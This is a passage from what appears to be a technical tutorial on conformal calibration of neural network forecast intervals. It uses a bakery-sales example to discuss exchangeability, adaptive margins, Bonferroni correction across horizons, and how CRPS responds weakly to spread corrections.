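The ranks are equally likely only if the calibration days and the new day are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent simulations with randomly drawn settings satisfy this, but bread sales don't, because a busy Monday makes a busy Tuesday more likely. And if the baker calibrates in spring, the scores will be too small for the tourist season. Neglia, Cini and colleagues (2025) add in *RESCP* that even with exchangeable data, no method can guarantee coverage in every situation with finite-length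 intervals unless it makes assumptions about the distribution.

One way to correct the intervals is to make recent past errors, or those from similar situations, count more. Neglia and colleagues feed the past errors into a recurrent network with random, untrained weights and compare its current hidden state with its earlier ones. Errors that followed similar states count more in the quantiles that set the interval's bounds. Their coverage guarantee holds only as the number of past errors grows without limit, and it assumes the process behind the data doesn't change over time.

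Another correction is to adjust the interval's width after every outcome. For 90% intervals, Huang and Qiu add a margin that grows by $0.9\gamma$ after a miss and shrinks by $0.1\gamma$ after a hit, where $\gamma$ sets the speed of adjustment. The margin is stable when one outcome in ten falls outside the interval. They keep a separate margin for each horizon, and the margin for forecasts three days ahead is adjusted three days late. If the errors are bounded, long-run coverage converges to 90% even without exchangeability. That 90% is again an average, and a similar method made rolling coverage worse in Cho and Matteson's river forecasts.

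*Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* keeps a sliding window of scores. After each outcome, it adds the newest score, discards the oldest and recomputes the threshold. It works with any score and any network that produces samples. To find the ends of the interval, it searches numerically for the values whose score equals the threshold. The tests used 90% intervals for one-step-ahead forecasts on six collections of real series. The table shows average coverage for an LSTM. The plain score is $|y-\hat\mu|$, and the scaled score divides it by the spread.

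| Series | Dropout, plain score | Dropout, scaled score | 15 networks, scaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly, mixed subjects | 90% | 82% | 90% |
| Daily, mixed subjects | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Monthly, economic | 87% | 90% | 88% |
| Daily pedestrian counts | 84% | 88% | 90% |
| Solar power | 90% | 89% | 91% |
| Wind farms | 86% | 87% | 84% |

Calibration brought most of the coverage averages fairly close to 90%, which was rare for the raw dropout intervals in earlier studies. But on the weekly series, dividing by the dropout spread lowered coverage by 8 points, while dividing by the spread of 15 networks did not. The dropout spread there predicted poorly which forecasts would have large errors. On solar power, coverage was about right, but the dropout intervals were less efficient than those from a network trained to output quantiles. The pedestrian counts include the pandemic, and no choice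 of score fully corrected for that change. The study tested only single-step forecasts, so it doesn't show how the method handles errors that accumulate over a longer horizon.

### Several horizons at once

When a forecaster has many independent series, such as records from different patients, each whole series can count as one observation. Only the series need to be exchangeable, so the days within a series can depend on each other. Stankevičiūtė and colleagues calibrate an LSTM this way. The LSTM forecasts all $H$ steps together, and each step gets its own threshold from the calibration series.

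The Bonferroni correction sets each step's interval at the stricter level $1-\alpha/H$ so that the intervals contain the whole path with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Each step then misses with probability at most $\alpha/H$, so the probability of at least one miss is at most $H \times \alpha/H = \alpha$, however the errors depend on each other. For a week of deliveries and a joint level of 95%, each day needs a 99.3% interval, which requires at least 139 calibration series. A single bakery can't supply that many, though a large chain might.

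With the correction, joint coverage against a 90% target was 94.0% on blood counts, 96.5% on brain signals and 89.7% on COVID-19 cases. The intervals were on average 6 to 12 times as wide as MC dropout's. If the errors on the ten steps of the brain signals had been independent, joint coverage would have been about 90%. It was about 6 points higher, which suggests that errors tended to occur together and that narrower intervals would have been enough.

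The COVID-19 test had 50 steps and 100 calibration series, so the formula gives a rank of 101 when there are only 100 scores. Only infinitely wide intervals would have the guarantee, so the 89.7% is an empirical result.

### What a correction does to the CRPS

Suppose the bakery's errors have a standard deviation of 20 loaves and the network's spread is only 10. The threshold on a long calibration record would be 3.92, twice the usual 1.96, which tells the baker to double the spread. Doing so changes the scores as follows:

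| | Spread 10 | Spread 20 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 95% intervals | 67% | 95% | 28 points higher |
| 95% interval score (loaves) | 178 | 94 | 47% lower |
| CRPS (loaves) | 12.2 | 11.3 | 7.5% lower |

This weak response matters when someone uses the CRPS to choose which version of a network to keep. If further training reduces the errors by 5% but shrinks a correct spread to 60% of the right size, the CRPS still improves slightly, while coverage falls from 95% to 76%.

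Greenbury and colleagues saw coverage get worse in some of their CRPS training runs while the validation loss kept improving. *Otter Weather* (2026) compares two optimizers, the algorithms that update the weights, for a weather network with dropout. One of them, Muon, consistently gave the better CRPS, but its ensembles were too narrow by a larger margin.

Comparing networks by CRPS before correcting their spreads can also lead to choosing the worse one. Suppose one network has errors of 19 loaves and a spread of 9.5, and another has errors of 20 and a spread of 20. Their CRPS values are 11.6 and 11.3, so the second network scores better. If the first network's spread is doubled, its CRPS falls to 10.7, which makes it the better choice. It is safer to correct every candidate's spread on calibration data first, and then compare their CRPS on later days. This needs more data, because training,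 calibration, comparison and the final test each require separate days.

If nobody will correct the spread, it is better to choose a model by its interval score at the levels that matter than by its CRPS. Greenbury and colleagues chose which saved version of each network to keep by its interval score, averaged over several levels. On the quantum fluid, this gave better coverage than choosing by the CRPS loss, and in most other cases the coverage was similar.
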